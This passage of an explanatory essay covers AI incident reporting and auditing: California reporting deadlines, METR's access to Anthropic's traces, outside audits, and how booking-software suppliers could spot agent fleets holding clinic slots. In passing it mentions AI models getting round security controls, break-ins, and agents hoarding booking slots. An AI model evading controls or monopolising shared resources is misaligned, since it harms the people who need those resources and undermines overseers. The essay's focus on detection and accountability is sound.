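The deadlines also have a weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only once a company knows about an incident, and that finding out can be expensive. If the false tip had been reportable in California, the 15 days would have started when Anthropic found it, not when the police received it 72 days earlier. A company that never searched its traces might never have to report anything. The same article says OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a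 model gets round security controls, but that wouldn't cover an agent that holds three slots, because it hasn't got round any controls.

Californians can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. Reports from developers are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names, so a bystander could learn how many incidents it had reviewed but not whether theirs was among them.

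### Who could carry out the audit

Developers have the traces and the staff to read them, but they also have the most to lose from what they find. A developer's own audit would be easier to trust if the developer disclosed how many traces it searched, what it searched for and how many planted examples it missed. The operator would also have to disclose how many agents it runs, when they run and any limits on holds or requests.

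Independent evaluators can check such claims if the company gives them access. METR's agreement with Anthropic, signed after the break-ins, gives it access to traces from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. METR would have to disclose those terms along with its findings so that readers could judge what it couldn't examine.

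An outside evaluator that needs an invitation may never get one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not include that requirement.

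Owners of shared resources can study their own logs without anyone's permission. A single clinic has too few patients to detect a rise in failed bookings from 4% to 5%, but a company that supplies booking software to 500 clinics could detect it within days. Without naming any patients, it could publish how many slot-minutes each identified fleet used and how many of the fleet's holds led to a booking. It would also have to disclose any business with the operators it was measuring, since a supplier that sells its own booking agent would have a reason to make competing agents look worse.
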